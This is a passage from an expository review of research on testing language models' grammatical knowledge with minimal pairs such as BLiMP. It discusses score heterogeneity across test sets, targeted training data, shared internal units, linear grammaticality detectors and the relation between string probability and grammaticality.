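Agreement between collections can be misleading too. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) had an LSTM practise learning simple artificial languages, then trained it on 8.5 million words of speech to children. It did slightly but statistically reliably better than an LSTM without this practice on all four collections of minimal pairs they used.

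Two of the four datasets were versions of SCaMP, one with plausible sentences and one with implausible ones. Both include sentence pairs that test recursion, the repeated use of one pattern, as in "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue". The artificial languages had also contained repeated patterns. When McCoy and Griffiths left out the recursion pairs, the two networks scored 73.3% and 73.2% on the plausible version, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the implausible version, a 0.9-point gain remained.

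In the plausible version, almost all of the apparent improvement in grammar came from recursion. Across the other phenomena, the prepared network did better on some and worse on others, with no clear pattern. An overall score can rise on several datasets because they all include the one phenomenon that improved.

### Large gaps within a high average

BLiMP's overall score is an average of 67 sets, so a model can score high overall while failing several of them. A model that got 61 sets entirely right and guessed on the other six would score 95.5%.

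A model's scores can vary widely between test sets. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (Renduchintala and Bhatia, 2026) reports that Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, scored 84% overall but about 50% on a set testing reflexive pronouns and on another testing which parts of a sentence a question word can come from. A small GPT-2 trained on 100 million tokens scored 75% overall but 21% on a set testing "only" with words such as "ever". That is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the model consistently preferred the ungrammatical sentences and must have been following some wrong rule.

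Renduchintala and Bhatia then asked whether the small model had simply seen too few relevant sentences. They took the nine sets on which it scored below 50%. For each one, they replaced 1% of the training text with documents that another language model had written to include the construction, and trained a new model from scratch. About 3,000 sentences in the added text showed the construction. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent:

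| Set | Original text | 1% other synthetic text | 1% targeted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Only" and words such as "ever" | 21 | 17 | 69 |
| Reflexive pronouns, displaced from their usual position | 37 | 45 | 79 |
| "What" or "that" with a distant gap | 24 | 25 | 41 |
| Question words and clauses used as subjects | 40 | 31 | 52 |
| Reflexive pronouns with a nearby distracting noun | 49 | 50 | 46 |

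Eight of the nine scores rose, though two stayed below 50%. The largest gains are good evidence that this kind of model can do much better on the pairs when it has relevant examples. The smallest gains, of 12 and 13 points, are weaker evidence, because adding unrelated synthetic text shifted one score by 11 points.

As with inoculation, the model may have learned only the pattern that the added sentences share with the test set. Renduchintala and Bhatia found that the model often improved on related test sets as well, but got worse on some others.

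### Do different tests use the same parts of a model?

Two tests can give similar scores even if a model handles them in unrelated ways. Some researchers have therefore looked inside models for parts that different tests share. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, examined seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion weights. A unit here is one of the numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes text.

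For each BLiMP set, they recorded how strongly every unit responded at the end of each sentence. They selected the 1% of units whose responses differed most reliably between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. If the selections for two sets were unrelated, about 1% of the units in one would also appear in the other.

When they split a set in half and repeated the selection on each half, between 63% and 95% of the selected units were the same. As a control, they took only grammatical sentences and randomly labelled half of them "ungrammatical". The overlap fell to 1.03%, so the shared templates alone did not produce the higher overlap.

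The sets of units selected for different kinds of agreement, as in "these casseroles disgust" and "that chair", shared between 15% and 23% of their units. The sets selected for agreement shared only 6% to 8% of their units with those selected for other phenomena. This suggests that the models process several kinds of agreement partly with the same units.

In another control, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced a noun or verb with another of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but kept the sentence grammatical. The units that responded to this change had a 13% overlap with the agreement units, close to the lower figure for different kinds of agreement and higher than the figures for other grammatical phenomena. Some of the shared units may therefore respond to how well words fit together rather than to agreement in particular.

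The researchers also repeated the selection for subject-verb agreement using SyntaxGym, Linzen and colleagues' Wikipedia sentences, and 40 naturally occurring pairs. The selected units overlapped with those from BLiMP more than expected by chance. This is better evidence of a shared mechanism than overlap within BLiMP, because the sentences came from different sources. But the overlap expected by chance is only about 1%, so the actual overlap can exceed it even if most of the units differ.

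Kryvosheieva and colleagues set the selected units to zero to test whether they mattered. Accuracy on new pairs from the same BLiMP set fell by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 points for randomly chosen units. The effect ranged from 0.8 points in one model to 20.9 in another. They did not disable the units shared by several phenomena or datasets on their own, so the experiment doesn't show that those units caused the drop.

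### A detector trained on one phenomenon

In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) looked for a general signal that a sentence is ungrammatical. If a model has such a signal, a detector trained on one grammatical phenomenon should also work on others.

They built very simple detectors. At the end of each sentence, the model's last layer contains a list of numbers, *x*. They averaged these lists over the grammatical sentences and over the ungrammatical ones, and took the difference:

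*d* = average for grammatical sentences − average for ungrammatical sentences

To classify a new sentence, the detector multiplies each number in *x* by the matching number in *d* and adds up the results. A positive total means "grammatical". If *d* is (4, 2) and *x* is (1, −1), the total is 4 − 2 = 2, so the detector classifies the sentence as grammatical. (Li and Kim first centred the numbers so that zero was a sensible boundary.)

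They applied this method to 25 models with between 14 million and 14 billion weights. In the first experiment, they trained detectors on example sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested them on the 67 sets in BLiMP. A detector succeeded on a set if it reliably beat one trained with shuffled labels, by at least 5 percentage points. The smallest model's detectors succeeded on 13% of the sets, and the best model's on 94%.

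In the second experiment, Li and Kim trained detectors on one BLiMP set at a time and tested them on each of 40 sets. The success rate was 56% on average and 94% in the best model. Leaving out tests on the same phenomenon lowered the success rate by only about 2 points, so the detectors also worked on phenomena they had not been trained on. Accuracy was still about 7 points higher within a phenomenon than across phenomena.

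Li and Kim tested several simpler explanations:

| Possible cue | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Words before the error | Apply the method just before the two sentences differ in grammaticality | No signal |
| Similar length or wording | Remove the estimated effect of similarity between sets | Accuracy stayed well above chance |
| Probability of the sentence | Train on improbable grammatical and probable ungrammatical sentences | Accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points |
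| Plausibility | Train on plausible sentences and test on implausible ones | Accuracy fell by 1.1 points on average |

The third control is especially useful because it reverses the usual relationship between grammaticality and probability, so a detector that had only learned to recognise probable sentences should have done badly on it. Detectors trained on grammar also succeeded on only 11% of datasets about other properties, such as truth and plausibility.

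These results are good evidence that several phenomena share a signal, at least in the larger models. But the signal is weak. In the five models with the strongest results, the detectors averaged 67% accuracy on English, where guessing would score 50%. Li and Kim did not alter the signal to see whether the models' predictions changed, so they don't show that the models use it.

The results can be reconciled with Kryvosheieva and colleagues' finding that most phenomena have largely separate units, because a detector can combine small differences spread over thousands of units, while a selection of the top 1% leaves most of them out. The detectors also used only the last layer.

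### What does a failure mean?

Researchers can also ask a model directly whether a sentence is grammatical. Hu and Levy (2023) argued that such prompts underestimate what models know about grammar. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) explains the argument with a model that has never seen the word "grammatical". Such a model could know the structure of the language as well as any other model and still be unable to answer the question. A wrong answer may therefore come from the extra demands of the task.

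Leivada and colleagues objected in 2024 that minimal pairs make the task too easy. People can judge a sentence on its own, without seeing a version that differs by one word, so a model that needs the comparison already differs from people. Leivada and colleagues also argued that if probability reflects grammar, some threshold should separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences.

Hu and colleagues reply that no such threshold should exist, even for a model that knows the grammar. A sentence's probability depends on how likely anyone is to express its message, as well as on whether the wording is correct. Suppose, with invented figures, that a particular error occurs once in every 1,000 attempts to express a message:

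| Message | Probability of the correct sentence | Probability with the error |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| Rare | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 trillion |

Within each row, the correct sentence is about 1,000 times as probable. But the incorrect sentence with the common message is ten times as probable as the correct sentence with the rare message. In a real example, GPT-2 gave "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people usually write about one moon.

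Hu and colleagues tested the theory on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. As it predicts, the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were correlated. For English, they also pooled the sentences and found that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, even after they adjusted for length and word frequency. When the two sentences came from the same pair, the grammatical one scored higher about 80% of the time.

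This answers the demand for a threshold well, since a model can miss a threshold for reasons unrelated to grammar. It doesn't fully answer the objection about people. Success on minimal pairs shows that a model's probabilities reflect a contrast, but not that the model could judge either sentence alone. A model's choices can fairly be compared with BLiMP's human scores, because those people also chose between two sentences, but not with people's judgements of single sentences.

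Li and Kim's detectors offer a partial answer, because they classify sentences one at a time. But their accuracy is modest and far from reliable, and the researchers needed labelled examples to find the signal. When choosing between the two sentences of each pair, the detectors did better than probabilities on some BLiMP sets in nearly all the models, and worse on other sets. On the sets where they did better, a poor probability score understated what the models had represented about the sentences.
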